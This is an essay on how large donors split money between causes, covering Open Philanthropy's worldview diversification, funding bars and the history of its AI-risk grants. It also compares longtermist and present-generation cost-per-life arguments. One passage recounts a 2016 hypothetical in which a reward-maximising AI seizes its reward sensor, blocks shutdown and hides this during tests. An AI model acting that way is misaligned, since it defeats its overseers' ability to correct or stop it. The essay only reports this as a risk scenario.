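The next dollar adds 60/x in the first cause and 40/y in the second, where x and y are the amounts already spent on each. The total is greatest when these returns are equal, so with $1 billion to spend, the first cause should get $600 million and the second $400 million. Moving another $100 million to the first cause would gain about 9 units there and lose about 11.5 in the second. If returns did not diminish, the first cause should get the whole billion.

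It is difficult to decide how to weight the worldviews. The 2018 plan describes a case in which one worldview has a 20 per cent chance of being right and, if right, offers opportunities 1,000 times as good as its rival's. That worldview gets 20 per cent of the money if the weights reflect only plausibility, but 99.6 per cent if they reflect plausibility multiplied by stakes. The staff expected to compromise between these approaches, and the funders of Good Ventures had the final say.

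They expected that at least half of all capital would probably go to the long-term future, and about 10 per cent to "straightforward charity", which for the time being meant GiveWell's recommendations. Karnofsky wrote that a version of himself less steeped in subjects such as AI risk would instinctively distrust him if he set no money aside for such charity. Science and policy would each get at least $50 million a year, partly so that the organisation could attract good advisers and become useful to other donors.

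### Hits-based giving

In an earlier essay on choosing grants when there is little evidence, written for Open Philanthropy in 2016, Karnofsky compared philanthropy to venture capital, where a few enormous successes make up for many failures. A $1 million grant certain to prevent 500 deaths has the same expected value as one with a 10 per cent chance of preventing 5,000. He was willing to fund work that was more than 90 per cent likely to fail if success would be valuable enough.

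He called this hits-based giving and pointed to the Rockefeller Foundation's agricultural research, which led to the Green Revolution, and to Katharine McCormick's support for the research behind the contraceptive pill. This approach required him to drop rules that GiveWell's readers might have expected him to follow, such as insisting on strong evidence, deferring to experts and avoiding controversy. He also accepted a greater risk of funding his friends' ideas, because he might miss the best projects if he refused to listen to people who shared his values.

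Coefficient Giving's *Hits-Based Giving* lists among its hits David Baker's laboratory at the University of Washington, which the organisation began funding in 2017, when Baker had trouble attracting steady support for designing proteins with machine learning. Baker shared the 2024 Nobel Prize in Chemistry. The misses include gene drives against malaria, which have advanced scientifically but have not yet saved lives, and advocacy for pandemic preparedness after COVID-19, where most of the proposed government money never came through.

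These lists cannot settle whether the approach works. Anyone who picks famous successes will leave out forgotten failures, a possibility Karnofsky acknowledged. GiveWell and Coefficient Giving ran a more direct test in 2025, when they assessed a sample of each other's grants. They agreed closely about GiveWell's grants, but Coefficient's grants scored roughly three times as high under its own methods as under GiveWell's. Coefficient's staff found it hard to isolate the causes, but were not surprised that GiveWell, which mostly funds well-evidenced programmes, was more sceptical about riskier grants. They responded by giving both sets of researchers equal weight.

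The discussion around *High-risk high-reward philanthropy*, a post on the EA Forum, raised the separate problem that a failed grant can leave the world worse off, for instance by intensifying competition between AI laboratories. Shareholders in a failed start-up, by contrast, can lose only what they invested. An average that leaves out the harm from failed grants will be too high. Coefficient's staff say they consider the worst plausible case as well as the best and want the worst to be acceptable. That is sensible, but for AI grants the worst case is about as hard to estimate as the best.

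### What 1,000x means

Coefficient Giving comes closest to a single measure on human health and incomes. Its *Cost-Effectiveness* describes a unit worth as much as giving $1 to somebody who earns $50,000 a year. The benefit of income is logarithmic, so a 1 per cent raise is worth the same to everyone. A dollar given to someone living on $500 a year, who is a hundred times poorer, therefore counts for 100 units.

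A year of healthy life counts for 100,000 units. Most studies find that people would give up between six months' and ten years' income for one, or $25,000 to $500,000 for someone earning $50,000 a year. The staff chose a figure within that range. The figure was 50,000 until 2021, when Open Philanthropy doubled it after reviewing surveys and other evidence, including interviews with poor families in Kenya and Ghana. The staff acknowledged that any exact value was fairly arbitrary.

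A grant's return is the number of units it produces per dollar. A funding bar of "1,000x" therefore means at least 1,000 units per dollar, or a healthy year for no more than $100. One grant that cleared this bar paid for a cheap scanner to detect lead in paint. Staff estimated the chances that regulators would approve the scanner, use it and get lead out of the paint. They multiplied these and estimated that the project would reduce the world's lead burden by 0.16 per cent, saving about 23,000 healthy years. The grant cost $350,000, so its estimated return was around 6,500x.

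The bar has moved a good deal:

| From | Bar | Highest acceptable cost of a healthy year |
|---|---|---|
| Before 2019 | 100x | $500 |
| 2019 | about 1,000x | $50 |
| 2021 | about 1,000x, with health worth twice as much | $100 |
| 2023 | about 2,100x | $48 |
| December 2025 | about 2,000x | $50 |
| July 2026 | about 1,000x | $100 |

The bar rises when staff find better opportunities and falls when they have more money to spend. Staff can also use a single bar to decide when to shift funds. If one health programme is turning away grants at 1,500x while another is making them at 1,000x, moving money to the first will do more good. In 2021 the staff were not confident that either the bar or the estimates they compared with it were correct to within a factor of two.

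### The $1 billion for GiveWell

That July, Coefficient Giving raised GiveWell's 2026 allocation from $175 million to $1 billion and cut its bar for health and wellbeing grants from about 2,000x to about 1,000x. A grant that just passes the new bar does about half as much good per dollar as one that just passed the old one.

The main reason was that Coefficient expected more money later, from Good Ventures and others. When many donors are about to fund similar programmes, the cheapest opportunities to save lives will soon be taken, so it makes sense to spend sooner. Charities also need time to hire staff and enter new regions before they can use much larger sums well. Coefficient warned that the expected money depends on "extremely volatile assets" and may never arrive.

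The possibility of transformative AI was another reason to spend a health budget now. If it arrives soon and goes well, it could make the world so much richer that poor countries need far less charity. Good Ventures had also long wanted to give faster, and Coefficient deferred to that preference more than before.

GiveWell received so much of the increase largely because of Coefficient's bar for funding. Coefficient estimates that its bar of 1,000x is equivalent to about 4.5 times GiveWell's cash benchmark. GiveWell's threshold was 6 times, so its weakest grants should still have been about a third better than the weakest that Coefficient would now accept. GiveWell can also spend large sums without Coefficient hiring many more people, since programmes that deliver medicine are easier to expand than research or advocacy. One of the grants under the allocation pays to give infants in Burkina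 Faso azithromycin, an antibiotic that cut child mortality by about 14 per cent in a large trial.

Berger thought that GiveWell's safer, better-evidenced grants had some additional value as worldview diversification, but Otis Reid, who leads the health and wellbeing work, thought the comparison of bars already captured their merits. The two also expect transformative AI to arrive at different times. None of this changed the decision, but it does mean that the organisation's leaders disagree about how to separate one worldview from another.

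Donors who think AI or biosecurity grants do much more good will see the $825 million increase as a mistake. That complaint is fair only if the money would otherwise have gone to those causes. Coefficient's AI budget roughly tripled in the same year, so its AI program probably lacked good grants and people to make them more than it lacked money.

### Beyond the last dollar

Berger had already questioned Coefficient Giving's traditional approach, which he called "marginalist", in his March 2026 letter for the organisation. Under that approach, staff shifted money between programmes until an extra dollar did about as much good in each. Budgets were now growing almost everywhere, and he wanted more attention on ambitious goals.

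He argued that many of the organisation's best grants had been far above the bar, but only after somebody had recruited a founder or in effect built the grantee. Such work looks poor at the margin because it takes up staff time for months before there is anything to fund. A team that moved $10 million from programmes at 1,000x to programmes at 1,200x would gain 20,000 healthy years, but it would gain 900,000 if it instead helped to create an organisation that used the money at 10,000x.

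Berger did not want to abandon the old approach. A funder that only checks whether a proposal meets its standard for funding has to stay open to other people's ideas, while one that takes charge of a whole problem can start treating grantees as subcontractors for its own strategy. He thought the right balance between the two approaches would differ by field. He still expected difficult choices between worldviews when budgets ran short.

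### Can the split be defended?

No common bar applies to both the azithromycin grant and the $160 million for alignment research at Resolution. Open Philanthropy's 2021 post on the bar expressly excludes farm animals and the far future, and refers to worldview diversification instead. But any budget that funds both health and AI grants implies an exchange rate between them. If the average person alive has 40 healthy years left, extinction would destroy 320 billion healthy years. At $100 per healthy year, a $100 million health grant adds a million healthy years. A $100 million AI grant would match that by lowering the probability of extinction by about 3 in a million.

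That comparison counts only people alive today, so it requires no view on chickens or future generations, and differences in values cannot be the reason for refusing to make it. The 2018 plan instead argues that many people reject this kind of calculation because they distrust speculative numbers, and that it is unfair to answer them with another one. This is a reasonable defence of keeping some money for well-tested programmes. It is less convincing as a reason never to estimate the effect of AI grants, since the lead scanner also passed the bar on a chain of guesses.

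The split is also somewhat arbitrary, as its defenders largely admit. The 2018 plan had three main worldviews. Coefficient Giving's *Worldview Diversification* now lists four, adding one that emphasises scientific and technological progress. If each worldview received an equal share, simply defining a fourth would cut the others from a third to a quarter. The organisation has no precise formula for the shares and accepts that it will "fail to maximize impact by any single standard". It argues that no neutral standard exists for choosing one worldview, and that pretending otherwise would only hide the judgement involved. It would reconsider if it came to believe that one worldview overwhelmingly dominated.

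Diminishing returns provide a firmer argument, but Karnofsky's numbers are out of date. In 2016 he thought that tens of millions of dollars a year could fund the best opportunities in a cause such as AI risk, and that spending much more would bring sharply lower returns. Coefficient expected to spend over $1 billion on AI in 2026. By Karnofsky's rule of thumb, twenty times as much money does about two and a half times as much good. That would be poor value if the field had stayed the same size, but Berger's letter gives a reason to think it has grown. By early 2025 the organisation's technical team had concluded that safety research was limited by money and talent, and no longer by a lack of useful directions. If so, the field can use much more money before returns fall sharply than it could in 2016, and a budget based on the 2016 estimate would have been too small.

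Fixed buckets can also leave both sides worse off than a bargain would. Suppose two buckets have $500 million each, and the risk of global catastrophe is equally likely to turn out high or low. A long-termist dollar does 10 units of good if the risk is high and 1 if it is low, while a near-termist dollar always does 1 unit by near-termist standards. The two sides could agree that the long-termist bucket gets $700 million if the risk is high and $200 million if it is low, and that the near-termist bucket gets the rest. The long-termist bucket's expected good rises from 2,750 million units to 3,600 million, and the near-termist bucket's rises from 500 million to 550 million.

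Open Philanthropy proposed bargains of this kind in 2018, along with "fairness agreements" that the two sides would have made before anyone knew how large the risks were. Its staff had not settled how to identify them. Changes since then have been less formal. The plan put GiveWell's share of Coefficient's giving at about 10 per cent, but it probably reached a third in 2026, so the buckets are not fixed. Coefficient justified that increase by comparing health grants with other health grants, now and in future years, rather than with what the money could do about AI.

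## How Open Philanthropy came to fund work on AI risk

In 2012 Karnofsky advised donors who feared human extinction to keep their money in a donor-advised fund until a better organisation than the Singularity Institute appeared. In 2016 Open Philanthropy planned to spend more senior staff time on AI risk than on any other cause, and much of that time was to be Karnofsky's. The staff still published most of their reasoning in those years, so outsiders can follow the change almost step by step.

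### Third on a list of catastrophes

GiveWell and Good Ventures started by studying catastrophes in general. By June 2014 their researchers had looked at asteroids, volcanic eruptions, nuclear weapons, pandemics, solar storms and climate change, and they had begun studying AI that January. They were looking for dangers that could alter humanity's long-term course and that few other donors were addressing. American philanthropists were spending hundreds of millions of dollars a year on climate change and tens of millions on nuclear security, but apparently less than $10 million on any of the others.

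In *Potential Global Catastrophic Risk Focus Areas*, Berger (2014) argued that the worst dangers were probably man-made. If people had faced a 10 per cent chance of natural extinction every 10,000 years, they would have had only about a 4 per cent chance of surviving for 300,000 years. New technologies have not existed long enough to provide similar evidence that they are safe.

Berger ranked AI third, after biosecurity and geoengineering (deliberately cooling the planet), and guessed that it would get less money than either. Most academic AI researchers did not regard powerful autonomous machines as a substantial risk, and he was inclined to defer to them. But he had not seen any credible researcher publish a rigorous assessment of why most researchers were unconcerned. He thought such an assessment might be worth paying for even if it concluded that the majority was right.

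In a note added to Berger's post, Karnofsky said he found the cause more promising "to a fairly substantial degree". He thought the stakes were so large that he would accept a fairly low probability of making a difference. He wanted to know whether researchers had good reasons for doing nothing yet or had never looked into the matter, and he suspected the latter.

### Puerto Rico, January 2015

That summer the Oxford philosopher Nick Bostrom published *Superintelligence*, a book about how superintelligent machines might cause human extinction. Karnofsky had skimmed it before it came out. In September 2016 he wrote for Open Philanthropy that he had thought its message was much the same as the Singularity Institute's, but clearer and more careful, and had expected AI researchers to ignore or pan it. Instead it received a good deal of praise. Stuart Russell, a Berkeley professor and co-author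 of the standard AI textbook, publicly agreed that there was a problem. The book's critics did not persuade Karnofsky, and none of the AI researchers among them used his own argument that future systems would be tools rather than agents.

The staff then paused their investigation because the Future of Life Institute, a new nonprofit led by the physicist Max Tegmark, was organising a conference on the subject. Jaan Tallinn, who had failed to persuade Karnofsky by phone and email in 2011, co-founded the institute and helped pay for the event.

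About eighty people met in San Juan from January 2 to 5, 2015, with no journalists present. According to the Future of Life Institute's *AI safety conference in Puerto Rico* (2015), the scientific organisers included all three founders of Google's AI laboratory DeepMind, as well as Russell and Google's director of research. One session was titled "Intelligence explosion: science or fiction?" An intelligence explosion would be a runaway process in which AI systems build ever better AI systems. Bostrom, Tallinn and Elon Musk gave talks, and Eliezer Yudkowsky sat on the panel with DeepMind's Shane Legg.

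Within two weeks, Musk pledged $10 million for research. In the announcement, reprinted in Robohub's *Elon Musk donates $10M to keep AI beneficial* (2015), he said, "Here are all these leading AI researchers saying that AI safety is important," and added that he agreed with them.

Open Philanthropy had sent two people to the conference: Howie Lempel, who worked on catastrophic risks, and Jacob Steinhardt, a doctoral student at Stanford who advised it on science. GiveWell's *Open Philanthropy Project update* (2015) called the conference "a major update". Many of the participants, along with others, had signed an open letter supporting research on making AI safe and beneficial. The letter's wording was broad, so Karnofsky did not read it as an endorsement of Bostrom's book. He concluded only that experts did not have the strong, unstated counterarguments he had always assumed they had.

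In March 2015, biosecurity was still Open Philanthropy's top priority among catastrophic risks, ahead of AI. Its staff were unsure whether Musk's funding had left any AI work for them to support.

### The first grant

Open Philanthropy helped the Future of Life Institute give away Elon Musk's money. The institute received nearly 300 research proposals. Applicants requested about $100 million in total, but the institute had set aside $6 million for this first round. Open Philanthropy added $1,186,000, and the institute funded 37 projects, ranging from teaching AI systems human preferences to keeping autonomous weapons under human control.

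Open Philanthropy's extra money also solved an accounting problem. Musk's donation had to be paid out in equal parts over three years, so any one- or two-year project would have left some of it unspent. Lempel rearranged some budgets to fit, and Open Philanthropy's money covered shorter projects.

Two years later, Open Philanthropy's *April 2017 Update on Grant to the Future of Life Institute* (2017) assessed what difference its contribution had made. Staff estimated that about eight of the 37 projects had been below the cut-off before the contribution. Six of these had gone fairly well and two had made less progress than expected. Some of the eight might have been funded anyway, with smaller budgets for the other projects. Daniel Dewey, who had helped the institute run the competition and had since joined Open Philanthropy, thought four of the 37 were especially likely to help the field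 grow and nine more were good enough that Open Philanthropy might have funded them itself. Lempel believed taking part had been worth the money but was less sure it had been worth his time.

The staff recorded other problems too. The institute was both their partner in choosing projects and a charity asking them for money, and its estimate of the number of strong proposals seemed too high to them. Some good applicants from leading universities withdrew between rounds, perhaps because the grants were small. Deep learning, the method of training many-layered neural networks on large amounts of data that nearly all of today's leading AI systems depend on, was under-represented among the winners. The staff had also grown more worried that some academics would relabel work they already planned as safety research.

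### Why "transformative AI"?

By early 2016 the staff had decided to make AI a major priority. Open Philanthropy assigned Dewey to it full-time, with significant help from Karnofsky and his colleague Nick Beckstead, according to its *Our Progress in 2015 and Plans for 2016*. Karnofsky explained why in two essays that May.

*Some Background on Our Views Regarding Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (Karnofsky 2016) introduced the term "transformative AI" for AI that changes the world as much as the agricultural or industrial revolution did. The definition doesn't specify how the system compares with a human mind, so a system could be transformative while falling far short of superintelligence. For example, it might read the scientific literature, propose hypotheses and design experiments well enough to speed up technological progress as much as the industrial revolution did, yet be very bad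 at running a company or understanding a joke.

To make the idea easier to apply, Karnofsky added a more detailed definition that AI could satisfy in any of three ways:

- AI systems could do everything human scientists do, without their help, in developing a technology that drives such a change.
- They could do the jobs that made up most of the world's full-time employment in 2016, or more than half of its wages, for about what people cost.
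- A technology that itself consists largely of AI, such as surveillance or autonomous weapons, could become the main driver of the change.

He wanted the broader term because narrower systems might bring their own dangers, and because his forecast depended on there being many routes to a transformation, some of which did not require reproducing most of what a human brain does. The definition did not involve consciousness or emotions, so he could avoid some long-running arguments.

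But "transformative AI" is a broad term, which makes the forecast harder to connect to the danger. An AI system that transformed society through surveillance would count towards the forecast even if nobody lost control of it. Karnofsky acknowledged that the idea of a catastrophic accident made sense only for certain kinds of transformative AI.

### The case in 2016, premise by premise

The argument for making AI a priority has four premises: transformative AI might arrive within 20 years, it could cause a global catastrophe, few funders were working on that danger, and useful work was already possible. Karnofsky stated an objection to each.

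Karnofsky put the probability of transformative AI by 2036 at 10 per cent or more, and was highly confident that a thorough investigation would produce a figure of at least 1 per cent. In the best available survey, by Bostrom and Vincent Müller, the average researcher gave a 10 per cent chance that machines would do most jobs as well as a typical person by 2034. Karnofsky gave this little weight, because people who answer such surveys seldom think hard about the question and may be unusually enthusiastic about AI.

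Karnofsky relied more on a list of "core open problems", the kinds of reasoning that people could do and AI systems could not. Dario Amodei, Chris Olah, Steinhardt and three other young researchers had written it. The list was not obviously long, and nothing on it clearly required decades of trial and error. Karnofsky thought that one to three further advances as general as deep learning might be enough. Deep learning had already cut the error rate in a leading image-recognition contest from 28.2 per cent in 2010 to 3.6 per cent in 2015, below a trained human's 5.1 per cent. By comparison, he gave no more than a 5 per cent chance that meat grown from stem cells would compete with ordinary meat within 20 years.

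Karnofsky conceded that such forecasting might be "an entirely futile exercise". AI researchers had been far too optimistic before the mid-1970s, and he thought there was a substantial chance he would have believed them. The AI researcher Andrew Ng had compared worrying about evil AI to worrying about overpopulation on Mars, though Karnofsky could find no systematic argument for that view. The 10 per cent figure has held up well, and most later forecasts have been bolder.

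Karnofsky's second essay, *Potential Risks from Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, dealt with the danger and what a donor could do about it. He worried about both misuse, for instance by a dictator or terrorists, and accidents. As an example of an accident, he described a system that learns by maximising a reward, as DeepMind's game-playing program did with the score in Atari games. A far more capable system acting in the real world might find that it could seize the sensor that reports its reward, set it to the maximum and stop anyone from switching it off. Testers would not see this behaviour if the system could not reach its sensor during tests.

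He did not think such accidents were very likely overall, because he expected people to take precautions, and he allowed that preventing them might be fairly easy. Open Philanthropy's earlier overview, *Potential Risks from Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, had even mentioned reward tampering as a reason for hope, since a machine busy doing that might do nothing worse. The behaviour could therefore be harmless or catastrophic, depending on how far the machine would go to protect its reward, which nobody could test in 2016.

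Karnofsky gave no figure for the probability that transformative AI would lead to catastrophe. If it were 5 per cent, a 10 per cent chance of building such AI would mean a 1 in 200 risk of catastrophe over 20 years. If both probabilities were only 1 per cent, the risk would be 1 in 10,000. Even that is ten times Berger's estimate of the remaining risk of a catastrophic asteroid strike, which was at most about 1 in 100,000 over the following century. The premise therefore holds even with considerable doubt about the probabilities, but it does not depend on the near-zero probabilities that Karnofsky had objected to in 2011.

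The evidence that funders were neglecting the problem was easier to check. In the 2015 overview, the staff put the annual budgets of MIRI (formerly the Singularity Institute) and Bostrom's Future of Humanity Institute at about $1 million each. They knew of no large private donor except Musk, who had turned most of his attention to OpenAI. But Karnofsky had worried during 2015 that whatever had convinced him was convincing everybody else. He also noted that several rich AI laboratories had expressed interest in reducing the risks and might do everything worthwhile themselves. A year later, Dewey (2017) reported in *Potential Risks from Advanced AI* that few other funders had appeared.

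Karnofsky's greatest doubt had long been whether there was anything useful to do. In 2011 he had told Tallinn that he thought AI would change so much before it became dangerous that early research would be irrelevant. The possibility of transformative AI within 20 years weakened that argument. Conversations with researchers had also persuaded him that some problems were worth solving whenever transformative AI arrived, such as how AI systems could learn what people value, or recognise that a situation differs from those they were trained on. Even if the research led nowhere, it would give young scientists a reason to enter the field, and they would be there when their work was needed.

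He still thought the work might be futile, and that it could do harm. Publicity about AI risk had already led to exaggerated press reports, which might encourage governments to regulate too early, and he believed regulation in 2016 would probably be unhelpful or worse. Researchers who opposed regulation might then become hostile to the whole subject. The 2015 overview added that early efforts might become redundant if other people did the most important work later, once the dangers were closer and easier to understand.

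The case supports a modest programme. If the chance of catastrophe is anything like 1 in 200, it is sensible to spend a few million dollars a year finding out whether research can reduce it. Karnofsky was not yet asking for much money. He expected criminal justice reform, farm animal welfare and biosecurity to receive at least $10 million each in 2016, while the AI team mostly prepared for later years.

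### How much was argument and how much was people?

In *Three Key Issues I've Changed My Mind About*, Karnofsky (2016) explained that he had gone from sceptic to advocate largely because he had reinterpreted experts' silence on AI risk. He now believed they were silent because no academic field was responsible for studying it.

Friends who worked in AI helped to change his mind. After he moved to San Francisco in 2013, they told him that their colleagues mostly found the subject uninteresting or feared looking unserious, but had no concrete reasons to dismiss it. In early 2016 his team also sought out AI researchers they did not know well, especially likely critics. They requested 35 conversations and had 25, about three quarters of them with established academics or senior industry researchers. Most of these researchers seemed broadly supportive, but most had spent little time on the question,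 and a few prominent researchers who were probably sceptical declined to talk. The conversations are decent evidence that there was no well-known refutation, but much weaker evidence about whether the danger was real, because most of the researchers had hardly considered it.

The forecast depended even more on a small group of people. Karnofsky described Amodei, Olah and Steinhardt as "close friends" he had met through GiveWell and effective altruism, and admitted that they were junior and unrepresentative. Amodei had also reviewed proposals for the Future of Life Institute's competition and argued for 11 of them to reach the second round. Four of those received grants. Steinhardt later ran a workshop that the programme supported.

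Others moved between the funder and the organisations it might fund. Dewey had worked at the Future of Humanity Institute and the Future of Life Institute. Luke Muehlhauser, who had answered Karnofsky in 2012 as head of the Singularity Institute, was now a GiveWell researcher. He wrote the reviews of surveys and past forecasts that Karnofsky used. Beckstead, who had also worked at the Future of Humanity Institute, was Karnofsky's housemate and led Open Philanthropy's grants to the effective altruism community.

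Karnofsky disclosed all this himself. He thought his changing social circle had played a relatively minor part, and he listed the danger of an "echo chamber" among his reservations. But outsiders could not check the judgements that mattered most. The conversations behind the forecast were undocumented, and his advisers had not published their list of open problems. He told readers he did not expect to convince them, because the only way he knew to reach his view was to become an expert or develop close, trusting relationships with experts. In June 2016 he added a link to *Concrete Problems in AI Safety*, a paper by Amodei, Olah, Steinhardt and others. The paper let anyone judge whether there was technical work to do, but it did not explain why transformative AI might be only 20 years away.

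Karnofsky changed his mind mainly because he had predicted that experts would dismiss Bostrom's book, and they did not. He also gave reasons that had little to do with AI. He had been reading history, and was surprised by how often philanthropists and thinkers such as Jeremy Bentham had been right about important questions through reasoning alone, without the repeated trial and error he used to think essential. Friendship alone does not explain the change well. Since 2007 Karnofsky had known people who worried about AI, but he had resisted their arguments for years, and Amodei had suggested on the 2011 call with Tallinn that there might be no danger to avert.

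Karnofsky's friends probably had more influence on how far and how fast he moved. Someone with the same public evidence but different friends could reasonably have stopped where Berger was in 2014 and paid for an independent assessment. Karnofsky's view prevailed because Open Philanthropy deliberately gave great weight to the judgement of individual leaders. He thought this was appropriate for hits-based giving, but it also let one person's change of mind redirect a large part of a fortune.

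### The first large grants

In 2016 Open Philanthropy gave $5.5 million to launch Russell's Center for Human-Compatible Artificial Intelligence at Berkeley. According to *More Concern From Silicon Valley Donors About the Risks of Artificial Intelligence*, this was most of the roughly $7.5 million it had given to work on AI risk by then. Russell wanted AI systems to learn what people value by observing how they behave, because people tend to leave important things out of their instructions. A robot told only to clean the bathroom might use a white dress as a rag, because nobody had told it that the dress was worth more than a clean floor.

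Open Philanthropy also wanted the grant to make safety research a normal academic career. Dewey explained in 2017 that professors, students and conferences each depend on the others, so a donor may have to pay for all of them at once. Open Philanthropy made another large grant to Yoshua Bengio's institute in Montreal and planned fellowships for doctoral students. It also supported MIRI, which Karnofsky had declined to recommend in 2012.

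Policy was harder. Dewey wanted experts who could advise governments and companies on what to do as transformative AI approached, but no university department trained people in both machine learning and geopolitics. He said "we're not really sure how to build this field", and his team was making small experimental grants to see who would do good work.

In January 2019 Open Philanthropy committed $55 million over five years, ten times the size of the Berkeley grant, to start the Center for Security and Emerging Technology at Georgetown University. The center was in Washington, near the people who would write any future rules for AI. Jason Matheny, who had run the US intelligence agencies' research arm, became its first director. He was to hire people who understood both technology and national security and have them produce analysis for officials, beginning with AI.

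## The case for putting most of the money into preventing extinction

By 2019 Open Philanthropy was committing tens of millions of dollars to work on AI, but AI was still only one of several causes it funded. Some donors think a real chance of human extinction is a reason to spend little on anything else. The clearest example is Jaan Tallinn, the main donor behind the Survival and Flourishing Fund (SFF).

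### How Tallinn came to give

Tallinn discovered the subject through the essays Yudkowsky wrote for the blog Overcoming Bias. He recalled in *Jaan Tallinn fireside chat 2018* that he was persuaded by the idea of recursive self-improvement, the process behind an intelligence explosion. He feared that it could start by accident in a laboratory and produce a system nobody could switch off. Tallinn read the argument as a programmer looking for a bug, and found none. He treats rival theories the same way and gives some probability to every argument he cannot fault. By 2018 he also took seriously a slower danger, in which AI systems never understand themselves well enough for a sudden leap but still become better planners than people. Looking for bugs is a good way to check whether an argument is coherent, but a coherent argument can start from a false premise, and nobody could test this one by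 running it like a program.

Jaan Tallinn was a large donor to the Singularity Institute when it had few others, among them Peter Thiel, the co-founder of PayPal. Over about a decade, Tallinn gave seed money to between 10 and 20 groups and projects, and gave more to those that did well. In 2017 he decided to give on a larger scale. He thought it quite likely that the human economy would not survive human-level AI, which would make any money he had saved for later worthless.

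Jaan Tallinn held most of his wealth in cryptocurrency when Kahn (2020) profiled him in *He's worried A.I. may destroy humanity*, and he tied his giving to its price. For 2024, he committed to give 20,000 times that year's lowest price of ether, a leading cryptocurrency, which came to $42 million. He funded $51 million of grants, according to *Jaan Tallinn's 2024 Philanthropy Overview* (Tallinn 2025).

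Tallinn considers engineered pathogens almost as great a risk as AI, because they are cheap and easy to use destructively. He still ranks AI first, because people can use their intelligence to control a pathogen but may not be able to control something more intelligent than they are.

Tallinn's published priorities are mostly restrictions on AI development. They have included speed limits, data-centre certification, off-switches, liability laws, labelling rules and committees with veto power. One critic told him that companies would find loopholes in such complicated schemes, and that he should fund local campaigns against new data centres instead. Tallinn agreed that the list badly needed updating. Some of his grants already support more direct pressure. In 2026 the Survival and Flourishing Fund recommended $1,017,000 from Tallinn and $480,000 from Moskovitz for PauseAI Global, which campaigns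 to halt development of the most powerful AI systems.

His giving extends beyond AI. For 2026, the Survival and Flourishing Fund also planned separate rounds of $2 million to $4 million each for climate change, animal welfare and human self-enhancement.

### The argument from future people

Longtermists begin with the number of people who could live if humanity survives. In *Astronomical Waste* (2003), Bostrom estimated that at least ten trillion potential lives are lost for each second of delay in settling the surrounding galaxies. Still, he concluded that safety matters far more than speed. Galaxies last for billions of years, so cutting the risk of extinction by one percentage point would be worth a delay of over 10 million years.

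The philosophers Hilary Greaves and William MacAskill applied this reasoning to donations in *The Case for Strong Longtermism* (2021). Their argument needs four premises:

- The future could contain vastly more people than the present. Their main estimate is a trillion trillion.
- A life counts equally whenever it is lived, and it is a loss if good lives never begin.
- People today can predictably change the odds of that future.
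- The best choice is the one with the highest expected value.

"The Case for Strong Longtermism", a paper by Hilary Greaves and William MacAskill, assumes at least a 0.1 per cent chance of an AI catastrophe this century and estimates that $1 billion of well-chosen spending would prevent at least 1 per cent of such catastrophes. Spending that $1 billion would therefore lower the risk by at least 1 in 100,000. On the paper's main estimate of the future population, every $100 would save a trillion lives in expectation. If only 100 trillion people will ever live, $100 would still save an expected 100 lives, while $100 spent on bed nets saves about a fortieth of a life. The FTX Future Fund made grants on similar longtermist grounds until it collapsed in 2022 along with its founder's cryptocurrency exchange.

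David Thorstad, also a philosopher, showed in *High Risk, Low Reward* (2023) that a high risk of extinction can undermine this argument. Suppose that every century of human life is worth v and that each century carries the same risk of extinction, r. Then:

value of the future = v × (1 − r) / r

If r, the risk of extinction in each century, is 20 per cent, humanity can expect only four more centuries. If a donor removes a fraction f of this century's risk, the gain is f × v, where v is the value of one century of human life, because r cancels out. Even removing all of this century's risk is worth only one century of life, since the same danger returns in the next.

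The result is very different if the danger is temporary. If the risk is 20 per cent this century and 0.01 per cent in every later one, cutting this century's risk by one percentage point is worth 100 centuries, compared with a twentieth of a century if the risk stays at 20 per cent. The longtermist argument therefore requires the risk to be high now and very low for a very long time afterwards. Some longtermists expect a superintelligence with the right goals to prevent all later catastrophes. That could happen, but the enormous numbers then depend on a forecast of what superintelligence will do over thousands of centuries, which is much harder to defend than a forecast of when it will arrive.

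Critics also object to basing decisions on tiny probabilities. With a trillion trillion lives at stake, a chance of one in a hundred billion billion of saving them is worth 10,000 lives in expectation, so by this reasoning a donor should prefer it to saving 1,000 people for certain. Karnofsky raised much the same objection in writing about Pascal's Mugging. Greaves and MacAskill reply that the probabilities in their argument are not so extreme. Governments and insurers do routinely take risks of one in 100,000 seriously, although a single gift of $100 changes the odds by only one in a trillion. The size of the future is a greater practical difficulty. If a grant would still look better than bed nets when its estimated effect is a million times too high, the calculation offers almost no protection against funding a useless grant.

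Distant effects are also hard to foresee. Most of what people do either fades or has consequences that nobody could have predicted. Longtermists answer that extinction is permanent, so the effect of a grant that prevents it cannot fade. This is a good answer to the worry about fading, but a grant meant to prevent extinction might raise the risk instead. Tallinn, who led a $124 million investment round in Anthropic, told Semafor, in *Co-founder of Skype invested in hot AI startups but thinks he failed*, that it was great to have a company focused on safety but that "this is proliferation". A larger future makes such a mistake worse in the same proportion as it makes success better.

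### The argument from people alive today

A donor can reject all of this and still put AI first, because preventing an AI catastrophe that would kill everyone now alive would save 8 billion lives. In 2011 Tallinn saw himself as a patient with a terminal disease, and such a patient can want a cure without having any theory about future generations.

Suppose that $1 billion in AI grants lowers the risk of extinction by 0.01 percentage points. That would save 800,000 lives in expectation, at $1,250 each. If the reduction were only a tenth as large, each life would cost $12,500. GiveWell's grants save a life for roughly $5,000, a little more than it estimates for the bed nets in the Congo. Per dollar, the AI grants would save four times as many lives as GiveWell's in the first case and 40% as many in the second. They would save the same number if $1 billion lowered the risk by 0.0025 percentage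 points, or 1 in 40,000.

The reduction in risk is the probability of the catastrophe multiplied by the share of that risk the money removes, and both numbers are guesses. The table gives the cost per life for $1 billion of spending.

| Chance that AI causes extinction | Money removes 0.01% of the danger | Removes 0.1% | Removes 1% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | $125,000 | $12,500 | $1,250 |
| 10% | $12,500 | $1,250 | $125 |

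People who disagree about AI grants often argue about how likely extinction is. Tallinn's estimate in 2011 was in double digits. If the risk is 10 per cent, $1 billion has to remove only one part in 4,000 of it to match the same money spent on bed nets. If the risk is 1 per cent, it has to remove one part in 400. The share of the risk that the money would remove matters just as much, and there is far less evidence about it.

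Other details move the break-even point less. For example, a child saved from malaria might gain 60 years of life, while the average person alive has perhaps 40 left. Counting years instead of lives raises the required reduction from 0.0025 to 0.00375 percentage points.

The cautious figure that Greaves and MacAskill used, a 1 in 100,000 reduction in extinction risk, works out at $12,500 per life for people alive today. At that cost, bed nets do more good for the present generation, so a donor has to count future generations to justify choosing AI. If the reduction were ten times larger, AI would be the better choice even for a donor who counted only people alive today.

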